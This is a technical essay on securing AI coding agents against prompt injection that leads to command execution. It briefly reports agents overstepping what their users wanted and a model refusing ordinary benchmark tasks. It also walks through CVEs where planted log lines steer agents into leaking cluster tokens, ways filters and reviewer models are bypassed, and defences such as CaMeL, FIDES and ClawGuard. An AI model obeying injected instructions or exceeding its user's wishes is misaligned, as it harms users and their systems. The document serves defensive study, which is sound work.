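According to OSV, by April 2026 only the port-forwarding tool in mcp-server-kubernetes failed to pass its arguments properly as a list. The attack in CVE-2026-47250, published in June, used another of the server's tools and needed no shell. One planted line in an application's log could lead an administrator's agent to supply options that made `kubectl` send the administrator's access token to the attacker. The attacker could then use the token on the real cluster with all the administrator's permissions, according to GitLab.

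The options in this attack arrived as separate items, and `kubectl` interpreted them as its developers intended, so the attack did not depend on a parsing error. The tool's programmers had not limited which options the model could use.

OSV's *CVE-2026-61459* (2026), published in July, describes a related flaw in the same server. The server checked for dangerous options, but an attacker could bypass the check through the resource type and name fields of three tools. If a value in either field began with a dash, `kubectl` could read it as an option and again send the token to the attacker. Version 3.9.0 fixed this flaw.

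In the scaling tool's code, the deployment's name is more exposed to injection than the namespace. The namespace follows the equals sign in `--namespace=`, so `kubectl` reads everything after the sign as the namespace, even if it starts with a dash. The deployment's name is a separate argument, so `kubectl` can read it as an option if it starts with a dash.

Both flaws can expose the administrator's token, but the June flaw scored 6.1 out of 10 for severity and the July flaw 9.3. Cal-CSIC's *Critical Argument Injection Vulnerability Contained Within MCP Server Kubernetes* (2026), an advisory from California's state cybersecurity centre, gives the July flaw 9.8 under an older version of the scoring system. Much of the gap between the June and July scores arises because the June score is based on a complex attack that needs a user's action, while the July scores are based on an attacker who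 can send requests straight to the server. An agent that reads hostile logs can trigger either flaw, so the lower score is not a good reason to delay the June update.

Agents other than Kubernetes tools have the same weakness. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* reports that most agent systems run their pre-approved commands with the shell disabled. The company's researchers still ran their own code on three popular agents without the user's approval, by passing options to programs that the agents treated as safe. They typed the injected text as the user, but they say the same text works from code comments, rule files and logs.

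### Limiting what a value can be

Trail of Bits recommends a sandbox as the main defence. For developers who cannot use one, it recommends giving each tool a handler, a short piece of code that validates the model's input before building the command. A handler for counting lines could look like this:

```
function countLines(name) {
  return execFileSync("wc", ["-l", "--", name])
}
```

The model supplies only the file name. The programmer has hard-coded the program and its option, so injected text cannot change either. For a program with subcommands, such as `kubectl` or `git`, the handler should hard-code the subcommand too, so that a tool for reading logs cannot delete anything.

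The two dashes mark the end of the options. `wc` treats everything after them as a file name, so a file called `-c` gets its lines counted like any other. Trail of Bits advises developers always to put this marker before outside input, and MITRE suggests the same fix for its `ls` example. The marker works only if the program follows the convention. Git, for example, uses two dashes to separate branch and commit names from file names, so it would treat a branch name placed after them as a file name.

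Validation can often exclude both metacharacters and options. If a field should hold a number, MITRE recommends converting the text to a number and then checking that it falls within the permitted range. Conversion alone would accept `-5`, which begins with a dash. For text, MITRE recommends accepting only values known to be good. This is easy for Kubernetes namespaces, whose names may contain only lower-case letters, digits and hyphens and cannot start with a hyphen. A check for those rules would reject `default; echo hello` and anything that `kubectl` could parse as an option.

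File names are harder to validate because almost any character is legal. MITRE's repaired check for the `ls` example requires names to start with a letter or digit, but it also rejects `notes.txt` because it doesn't allow dots. A tool with this check would be of little use in a software project. Passing file names in an argument list, after the end-of-options marker, is usually better.

Sometimes the handler can check that a value refers to something real. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) describes a flaw in mcp-server-git, which gives agents access to Git. Two of its tools passed values that Git could read as options, which let an attacker overwrite files. The fix rejects any value that starts with a dash, then uses Git to check that the value names an actual branch, commit or similar reference. The leading-dash check is simple, but developers keep leaving it out. Nine months later, OSV's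 *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) reported that three tools in a different server, git-mcp-server, lacked it, so an attacker could write files outside the repository.

Some tools have to let the model choose options, for instance to make a search ignore case. Trail of Bits points out that blocking every option would break such tools, and that blocking only the dangerous ones requires understanding everything each program can do. Common utilities have hundreds of options between them. A list of permitted options is easier to maintain, because the programmer only has to understand those options. It is also safer, because it already excludes any dangerous option that an update adds to the program.

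None of these checks shows who chose a value. `production` is a valid namespace and `0` can be a valid number of copies, so if an instruction in a log entry causes the model to scale a shop's live website to zero, every field passes validation and the website goes down.

### Can a coding agent do without a shell?

Handlers work well for tools with a narrow purpose, but a coding agent's work is hard to predict. The agent may need to search thousands of files, pass the results through two other programs and write a short script to analyze the output. A shell lets the model do all this with programs it can already use. The starting agent in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) has only two tools, a file editor and Bash, which it can use to search the repository, inspect the build settings, run tests and review its changes.

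Many of those actions are routine, however, and developers can write a narrow tool for each. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compares six ways of giving coding agents their tools, including a shell alone and a set of simple tools that repackage common shell actions without adding new abilities. The study found that more structured basic tools made agents up to 4.7 times as consistent across repeated attempts. This result doesn't measure how well agents withstand attacks, but it suggests that replacing routine shell commands with narrow tools doesn't have to make an agent worse at its job.

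Pipes and loops don't always require a shell. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compares five tool interfaces for agents that do office work. In one, the model writes a small Python program that can call only functions from an approved catalogue. The program runs in a restricted environment without a shell, but it can still repeat calls, run several at once and feed the result of one into the next, which gives the agent much of a shell's convenience. A catalogue written in advance is more likely to lack something the agent needs in software development than in office work.

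A coding agent can usually edit a project's tests, and tests are code, so an agent that can also run them can execute shell commands without a shell tool. If injected text leads the model to write `echo hello` into a test and then run the tests, the command runs, even if the test tool takes no arguments that an attacker could inject into. Removing the editor or the test runner would close this route, but it would also make the agent much less useful.

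Narrow tools also provide little protection if the agent still has a general shell, because an attacker can use injected text to direct the model to the shell. To get the protection, a developer has to remove the shell or restrict it separately.

The server has to enforce the restriction as well. mcp-server-kubernetes had settings meant to limit an agent to certain tools, such as read-only ones. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026) reports that the server applied these settings when it listed its tools but not when it ran them, so a client that knew a hidden tool's name could still call it. An administrator who checked the list would have thought the limit was working. Version 3.6.0 fixed the flaw.

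### The command itself

An argument list affects the four paths from outside text to a command differently:

| Path | What an argument list stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Program-inserted value | Metacharacters in the value | The program reads the value as an option |
| Model-copied value | Metacharacters in the value, provided that the model fills in a field or a list | The program reads the value as an option |
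| Steered argument | Metacharacters in the argument | The argument works as an option, or is valid but harmful |
| Steered command | Nothing, unless the command depends on shell operators | The model issues the attacker's command |

The condition on model-copied values matters for coding agents because their terminal tools usually take a command string. A developer could change the tool to accept a list of arguments, which would make quoting unnecessary, but the tool would no longer support pipes and redirection.

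Passing arguments without a shell would not stop an injection from steering the model into running a command such as `["echo", "hello"]`, which needs no shell operator. If the tool accepts any program name, the model can even name a shell as the program and give it a command string, in which the shell will interpret metacharacters.

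## Can a command be checked before it runs?

An argument list doesn't help when the model issues a command it shouldn't. The model only proposes the command, so the harness can still stop it. Anthropic points out that Claude Code enforces its permission rules itself, so instructions in a prompt or rule file can change what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. The same is true of injected text.

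Agents use five kinds of check at this point, and most combine several.

| Check | How it decides | When it interrupts the user |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden list | Blocks commands that match a pattern and lets the rest through | Never, unless a pattern is set to ask |
| Permitted list | Runs commands that match a pattern | Whenever a command is not on the list |
| Parsing | Splits the line into separate commands and applies the lists to each | When a part is not permitted or the parser cannot follow the line |
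| Second model | Compares the command with the user's request and a written policy | Seldom, usually after it has refused several commands |
| Person | The user reads the command and answers | Every time |

### Lists of commands

A list of forbidden commands lets through any harmful command its author did not think of. If a list of permitted commands omits a harmless one, the user has to answer an unnecessary question, but the omission does not let anything dangerous run.

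Most lists match the beginning of a command, so one rule can cover `git log` with any options. When rules conflict, the more restrictive one usually applies. Claude Code first checks the rules that block commands, then those that require the user's approval, then those that allow commands, and a rule allowing a specific command cannot override a broader rule that blocks it. For commands that need to run outside the sandbox, Codex applies the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*.

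Users write many of these rules themselves, often by choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt. In VS Code, an approval can cover one exact command, every command with the same beginning, or all commands (VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development*). A rule for every command that begins with `python` permits any Python program, which is far more than the counting that a rule for `wc` permits.

Such broad rules are common. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule permitting shell commands by June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which amounts to much the same. (It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules.)

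Lists of forbidden commands are useful against honest mistakes, because a model that makes one will usually write the command in its ordinary form. They are less useful against an attacker, who can choose a wording that the list doesn't match. Anthropic warns that a rule of this kind "isn't a security boundary around the program", and teaching slides from UT Austin call such patterns "guardrails against accidents".

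### The filter reads the line before the shell does

A filter has to check a command before the shell has interpreted it. In `wc -l *`, for example, the filter receives an asterisk, but the shell replaces it with a list of file names before running `wc`. If the filter interprets a line even slightly differently from the shell, it can approve one command while the shell runs another.

The parsing errors in the 2025 KAIST survey came from checking a command's text before the shell changed it. In 2026, Adversa AI found filters that failed in the same way in 10 of 11 open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). Adding more forbidden patterns does not fix this, because the filter would still check the text before the shell changes it.

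A safer check parses the line with the shell's own grammar and asks the user about anything it cannot fully parse. Claude Code splits a line at semicolons, pipes and other operators, and runs it without asking only if every part is permitted, so putting a harmless command first does not exempt the rest. The line `echo hello; wc -l notes.txt` runs without a prompt because both programs belong to a built-in set that Claude Code treats as read-only. Claude Code also asks about any command longer than 10,000 characters, which is more than its parser handles.

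Codex splits a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by operators. If the script contains a redirection, variable, wildcard or loop, Codex treats it as one command. A rule that permits `echo` therefore does not permit `echo hello > greeting.txt`, which could overwrite a file. For the same line, Claude Code checks `greeting.txt` against its rules for editing files.

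The read-only set shows how hard it is to identify harmless commands. Claude Code treats changing folders and some uses of Git as safe on their own, but requires approval to run one after the other, because Git can run programs that the new folder specifies. A command that only reads can also contribute to harm. For example, `cat` can put a password into the model's input, and a later command could send it elsewhere.

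Even a perfect parser only identifies the program that a command will start. In the 0DIN demonstration, the command looked like routine setup, but the danger was in what the script fetched after it started. Someone has to judge whether the command makes sense for the task, and until recently that was usually the user.

### Do people read approval prompts?

In Anthropic's study of this question, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about the approval prompts.

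The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved, and missed six that they rejected. Roughly one command in ten would have got past both the testers and the model.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approval prompts with the reviewing model, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and a developer might be more careful on a real machine. But the lack of risk doesn't readily explain why the testers caught fewer commands as a session went on, as one would expect from approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading. The commands in the study were also plainly dangerous, while injected commands can be harder to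 spot because a false diagnosis in a log can make a harmful repair look sensible.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. This somewhat supports the argument that people pay attention when an agent asks fewer, more meaningful questions, though users may reject a plan only because they prefer another design.

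The study only partly supports that argument. Testers did better when they had seen fewer prompts, but even early in a session they approved about five in six dangerous commands. Asking less often is therefore not enough unless something else catches most of the dangerous commands.

Too many permission prompts also lead people to turn the checks off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts disabled. Some OpenAI staff had permitted every command beginning with `python`.

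### Review by a second model

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can now send a proposed action to a second model rather than to the user. This is the default in Claude Code's interactive sessions, and Cursor has recommended it since May 2026.

The second model reviews only what simpler checks have not settled. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, commands on the permitted list run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox if they can, and the rest go to the reviewer. Codex's reviewer considers only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary.

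*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

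Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the two stages of Claude Code's reviewer. The first stage quickly decides whether to allow an action, and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about it before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

The second stage also increased the number of dangerous actions that got through. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. The agents in these cases had overstepped without any injection, and the reviewer was an older model than today's default.

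#### What should the reviewer see?

Hostile text that misleads an agent can also mislead a reviewer that reads it. When Claude Code sends an action to its reviewer, it includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes the results of those calls. An instruction in a log can still mislead the agent, but the reviewer never receives it.

The drawback is that the reviewer lacks evidence, so it may not be able to tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up. Codex's reviewer does receive relevant tool results, and Cursor's can open files, such as a script the command would run. Reading a hostile setup script could expose the danger, but it also lets the script's author write text aimed at the reviewer.

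Published tests of these reviewers are encouraging but uneven. OpenAI's reviewer refused 99.3% of synthetic injection cases that involved running remote code, exposing secrets or uploading data. The rate fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues also included deletions and tampering, though they considered most of the additional misses not very serious.

Anthropic commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each through a browser tool. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so there was almost nothing for the reviewer to stop. The effect of review is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer, so it stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.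 OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

None of the three companies presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers misled the company's reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* calls the company's reviewer "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and recommends an allowlist to users who want strict control. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

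An agent may try again after a refusal, so the number of attempts matters here too. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic. Codex ends the current turn after three refusals in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

Users can also reduce the number of reviews. OpenAI advises them to extend the sandbox to cover routine work and to permit specific commands, such as one project's test command, rather than a whole interpreter.

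### ClawGuard: a list for each task

A general list has to permit everything that any task might need. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, propose writing a new list for each task, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. They built the system for OpenClaw, and it works as follows:

1. The user describes the task, and the model drafts rules for the commands, files and network addresses that it will need.
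2. The user reviews the rules and can change them. A fixed set of bans, such as one on reading stored credentials, always remains in force.
3. The agent starts work, and ClawGuard compares every tool call with the rules.
4. ClawGuard blocks a call if any part of it is forbidden and runs it if every part is permitted. It asks the user about anything else, including commands that appear to be disguised.

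Suppose the task is to summarise a web page and save the summary in a reports folder. The rules permit fetching the page and writing to the folder, but forbid shell commands. If text on the page leads the model to try to run `echo hello`, ClawGuard still blocks the command. The user also answers only one question about the whole task, which is closer to approving a plan than to approving each command.

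Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models. For attacks in skill files, it raised the average share of attacks prevented from 57% to 87%. On two collections of attacks through MCP tools, the share rose from 62% to 90% and from 76% to 94%. It made less difference to attacks in web pages and local files, because the models already resisted at least 92.8% of those without it. (The paper's introduction claims a perfect score on these with ClawGuard, but the detailed results include two just below 100%.)

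The security tests automatically refused every request for approval, so they measure ClawGuard with a user who never approves a bad command, but Anthropic's testers approved most such commands. When the tests refused every request, the agents kept 87.4% of their usual success on ordinary tasks. They kept 95.1% when users could approve up to three actions per task, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many attacks would succeed in that more realistic setup. The checks increased the use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, by about 5%.

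Six of the skill-file attacks succeeded against most of the models even with ClawGuard on. They changed the agent's judgement rather than its tool calls, for instance by having it give certain websites a high score in a review, so there was no forbidden action to block.

The evidence for coding agents is indirect. With ClawGuard, agents kept 94.9% of their usual success rate at fixing real software bugs without any approvals, but attacks were evaluated separately, not in the repositories the agents were repairing. Rules for repairing software usually have to let the agent run the project's tests, so malicious commands could still run through test code.

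## Can the model be stopped from obeying text in its data?

Filters and reviewers check a command after injected text has already led the model to write it. A more thorough fix would stop the model from following the injected text, as passing arguments to a program as a list prevents command injection. This is hard because the model receives its user's request and a stranger's log entry as one stream of text.

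### The comparison with SQL injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 against expecting a fix for prompt injection like the parameterised queries that fixed SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the centre, argues that a database engine processes instructions and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but can only reduce how often a model obeys injected instructions and how much harm follows.

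Next-token prediction proves less than David C suggests, because a model can learn to treat a log differently from a request, and recent models have largely done so. But the argument is right that there is no guarantee, since nobody can show that a model will do this for every sentence an attacker might write. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, says that 99% is a failing grade in security, because an attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%.

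Parameterised queries protect a database by changing which text it interprets as SQL, not by making it better at recognising malicious text. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to agents. They believe careful design may keep a whole system secure even if the model inside it remains vulnerable. For example, a model that chooses commands without reading the log can't follow instructions hidden there.

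David C's advice is compatible with this reply, as it puts safeguards outside the model ahead of attempts to keep malicious text out, and points to the work of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. The disagreement is mostly about whether "prompt injection" means a weakness of the model or of the system around it. The practical difficulty is that restricting what an agent reads also limits what it can do.

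### Training, marking and screening

Most defences are still attempts to improve the model's judgement. In instruction-ranking training, developers teach a model to prioritise its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) first, the user's instructions second and text from tools last. If the user asks only for a summary of a log, and the log contains an instruction to run `echo hello`, the trained model should write the summary without running the command.

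SecAlign, a training method, cut the success rate of attacks from 96% to 2%, according to *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026). The paper also cites Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7, a 2025 model, blocked 88% of injections on the company's own test.

More recent models are better at resisting injected instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each of five models that had no protection beyond their training. The attacks came from a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from instruction ranking.

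Some of the low attack rates may also overstate how well the models resist injection. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an attack rate of 2.1%, but it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may have failed at the attackers' tasks too. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even without any injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model recognised the benchmark as a security test, in which case it might refuse less in real use.

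Ranking also depends on the harness putting text in the right place. Many coding agents add rule files to the model's own instructions, which could give an attacker's AGENTS.md a higher rank than a log entry.

Marking labels the outside text without changing the model. A harness can put a log between tags or encode it so that it looks different from the user's request, a technique called spotlighting. It can also repeat the user's task after the log. These methods are easy to add, and David C cites Microsoft's finding that marking makes injection harder. But the model can still fail to act on the marks.

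A detector is a separate program, often another model, that screens tool results before the agent reads them. Some detectors block a suspicious result entirely, while others remove only the suspicious part and pass on the rest. PromptArmor, which uses a language model as the detector, reportedly kept the attack success rate, the false positive rate and the false negative rate all below 1%. Results depend heavily on the setting. In Shah's cloud logs, two commercial filters missed nearly every planted instruction.

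Maloyan and Namiot report that attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than the original tests suggest. Adaptive attacks succeeded 78% to 93% of the time against six detectors, for which the reported rates had all been below 12%.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which splits an agent's work between two large language models (LLMs). A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads outside text. The privileged model never reads that text. It refers to the quarantined model's results by name, so it can pass them on without reading them.

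*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) identifies a gap in this pattern. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An injection in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The agent then follows the plan but sends the document to the attacker.

Their system, CaMeL, closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison's account and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the steps:

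1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables that the privileged model does not read.
3. If the plan needs something from a piece of text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a format set by the plan.
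4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, listing its sources and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool, which checks the arguments and their records and allows or denies the call. The system can ask the user to approve a call that the policy doesn't allow.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out which Kubernetes namespace an application's log is complaining about, then list the pods in it. In simplified form, the plan might be:

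```
log = read_log("web")
name = ask_quarantined("Which namespace reports the error?", log)
run_shell("kubectl get pods --namespace=" + name)
```

A stranger has written an instruction in the log to run `echo hello`. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this instruction can also run shell commands. In CaMeL, the privileged model finishes the plan before the log is opened, so the plan doesn't include running that command. The instruction may still fool the quarantined model that reads the log, but that model can only return a value.

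That value could still be `default; echo hello`. Without a policy, the third line would put it into a command string and the shell would run both commands. But the record for `name` lists the log as a source, and the command inherits that source. So a policy that allows `run_shell` only when the whole command comes from the user or the plan stops the call. It also stops the call when the quarantined model has not been deceived and has correctly copied a hostile namespace.

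The policy would also block the legitimate value `default`, because it checks the text's source and not its content. A better plan would list pods with a narrow tool that validates the namespace and passes it in an argument list. The policy could then accept a namespace from a log, since the worst result is a list of the wrong pods. Scaling a deployment would still need a stricter rule.

False data can still mislead an agent that uses CaMeL. If the plan is to clear a cache when the log shows a full disk, a false log entry can trigger the clearing. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses between steps already in the plan but can't add new ones. Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge that someone has to write and update the policies, and that users may tire of approving the calls the policies don't allow.

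The policies also apply to one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects this only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long and costly investigation. Their extension of CaMeL, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a model of its possible states and checks the rules before any tool runs. If a rule fails, CaMeLoT returns the failing path to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. CaMeLoT handles loops conservatively by design, so it also blocks some safe plans.

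### When one agent instructs another

Many systems now have a main agent that gives tasks to specialised ones. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically cover such a system as a whole, even if every agent in it uses CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed an injection passing between three agents running on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. One agent fetched the records, which contained an injection, and the main agent included the summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messaging. The third agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the injection and planned an extra email to an outside address. The first two agents had followed their plans correctly. Similarly, Sentry's agent Seer turned a planted error report into a recommendation for a coding agent.

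In any system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change the plan. The proof of this assumes that agents can pass one tool's results to another, which is usually why people connect them.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two parts, an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, so outside text must go in the variables, which keep their records. On the benchmark, the average attack rate across the five models was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

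### FIDES: labels that allow a closer look

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan everything in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that lets the planning model work step by step and decide when to look at outside data.

Each piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything made from both kinds is untrusted. The confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that combines them:

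```
{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}
```

FIDES also labels the model's own input. When a tool returns data that would make the input untrusted, FIDES hides the data in a variable. The model can pass the variable on without reading the data, as in CaMeL, or it can read the data. Reading it makes the input untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions, such as a bank transfer. A second policy allows data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. This second policy would be hard to apply to shell commands, because a terminal tool has no separate field for the recipient.

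FIDES can also extract a limited answer from a variable without showing the planning model its full contents. For example, the planning model can query a quarantined model about whether the log contains a disk-full error, with the answer restricted to yes or no. The answer still comes from untrusted text, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. The attacker can still choose the answer, so the action must do little harm if the answer is false.

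Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the original AgentDojo with GPT-4o. A basic agent without policies carried out 152 injections. Asking the model at the start to discard any tools it wouldn't need reduced the number to 20, though that would help a coding agent less, since most coding tasks need the terminal. FIDES without its policies allowed 21, because the model could open a variable and then continue as usual. With the policies on, no injection succeeded. (The benchmark counted three successes, which the researchers judged to be scoring errors or actions that the policy permitted.)

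### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an agent that reads untrusted text. All six are designed so that the text, once read, cannot trigger any action with harmful effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed commands and never reads their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
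| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the arguments of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns an answer in a strict format | Distort the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads the outside text | Distort the values that the second model returns |
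| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | Distort the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query, in case it contains pasted hostile text | Distort the query |

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" applies its patterns to an assistant that sorts a user's files, where the attacker controls a file's contents and name. If the model has a full shell, any file it reads could lead it to run any command. Even if the model is restricted in advance to `find` and `mv`, which search for and move files, an injection could still make it move private files to a public drive.

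Map-reduce works better here. To collect tax documents, the controlling model sends each file to a separate model, which can only answer yes or no. A hostile file can then end up in the wrong folder, but it can't affect the other files. The program that moves the files still needs an argument list.

### What the separation costs

Costa and colleagues also measured how many ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

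| Environment | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES reduced the average completion rate across the four environments from 84% to 50%, partly because the model had difficulty handling variables. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o1, a model trained to reason at length, the completion rate in the travel environment rose from 41% to 68%. A better model cannot recover all of the loss, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

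Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL completes 77% of tasks on AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks divided among several agents. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. These tests used no policies, so the losses come from having to plan without reading the data. Adding policies would probably lower the completion rate further.

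Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that such comparisons make the unprotected agent look better than it is. In practice, that agent would repeatedly ask its user for approval, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action breaks a policy. They report that even basic labels cut approvals by up to a third without reducing the number of tasks completed.

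The agent Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies. In its developers' tests, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any user approvals. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user vouches for the email once and the agent carries out all ten.

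This reduces the number of approvals, but the researchers counted them when there was no attack and assumed that the user would approve. A user who approves a hostile email is trusting everything in it. In Anthropic's study, testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they were shown one at a time, and an instruction buried in a long email would be harder to notice.

### Why open-ended coding is the hard case

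Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final answer can complete it whatever the data contains. If S(*d*) is the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data is *d*, at least one sequence must belong to every such set:

```
⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d
```

Saving the line counts of every file in a folder to a report is data-independent, because the same command works whatever the files contain. Fixing a failing test is not data-independent, because the agent has to read the error to know which file to open, and read the file to know what to change.

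A planner can prepare branches for what it might find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that this can work for agents that operate a computer through its screen, even though the screen keeps changing. But it says the main limit is dependence on data, because a vague task makes the planner prepare exponentially more branches. "Fix the failing test" is a very vague task. Yes-or-no questions would help narrow down the cause, but the agent eventually needs the error message and the code, which are free text.

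CaMeL's planner also has to write the code that handles a tool's result before the tool has run, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the result's format to every tool. This takes little work for a calendar or a database, but it is harder for a terminal, which can run any program, each with its own output format.

Untrusted text would also have to be kept out of the planner's own input. CaMeL trusts the user's request and the tool descriptions, but some coding agents also send the model every file name in the project, and many send the project's rule files. Either could carry a stranger's instruction directly to the planner.

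The safest coding agent that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues could design never reads outside code or documentation itself. A quarantined model reads this material and gives the agent a strictly formatted list of the available functions, with names of at most, say, 30 characters. This might be enough to call a library, but the agent gets no explanations or examples, and it could not repair the library's code without reading it. The researchers think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model.

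Suppose instead that the quarantined model reads the code and writes the repair, and the planner saves the repair to a file without reading it. The repair is untrusted data, and running the tests would execute it. A strict policy would block the tests, leaving the agent unable to check its work. A looser policy would let a stranger's text reach the shell through the repaired code, even though the planner never read it.

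## What limits the harm once an injected command runs?

A running command can do very little without the kernel, the core of the operating system. It must make a request to the kernel to open a file, connect to a server or start another program, and the kernel can deny that request. The kernel decides based on the file or address requested, so the command's wording and the model's reason for issuing it make no difference.

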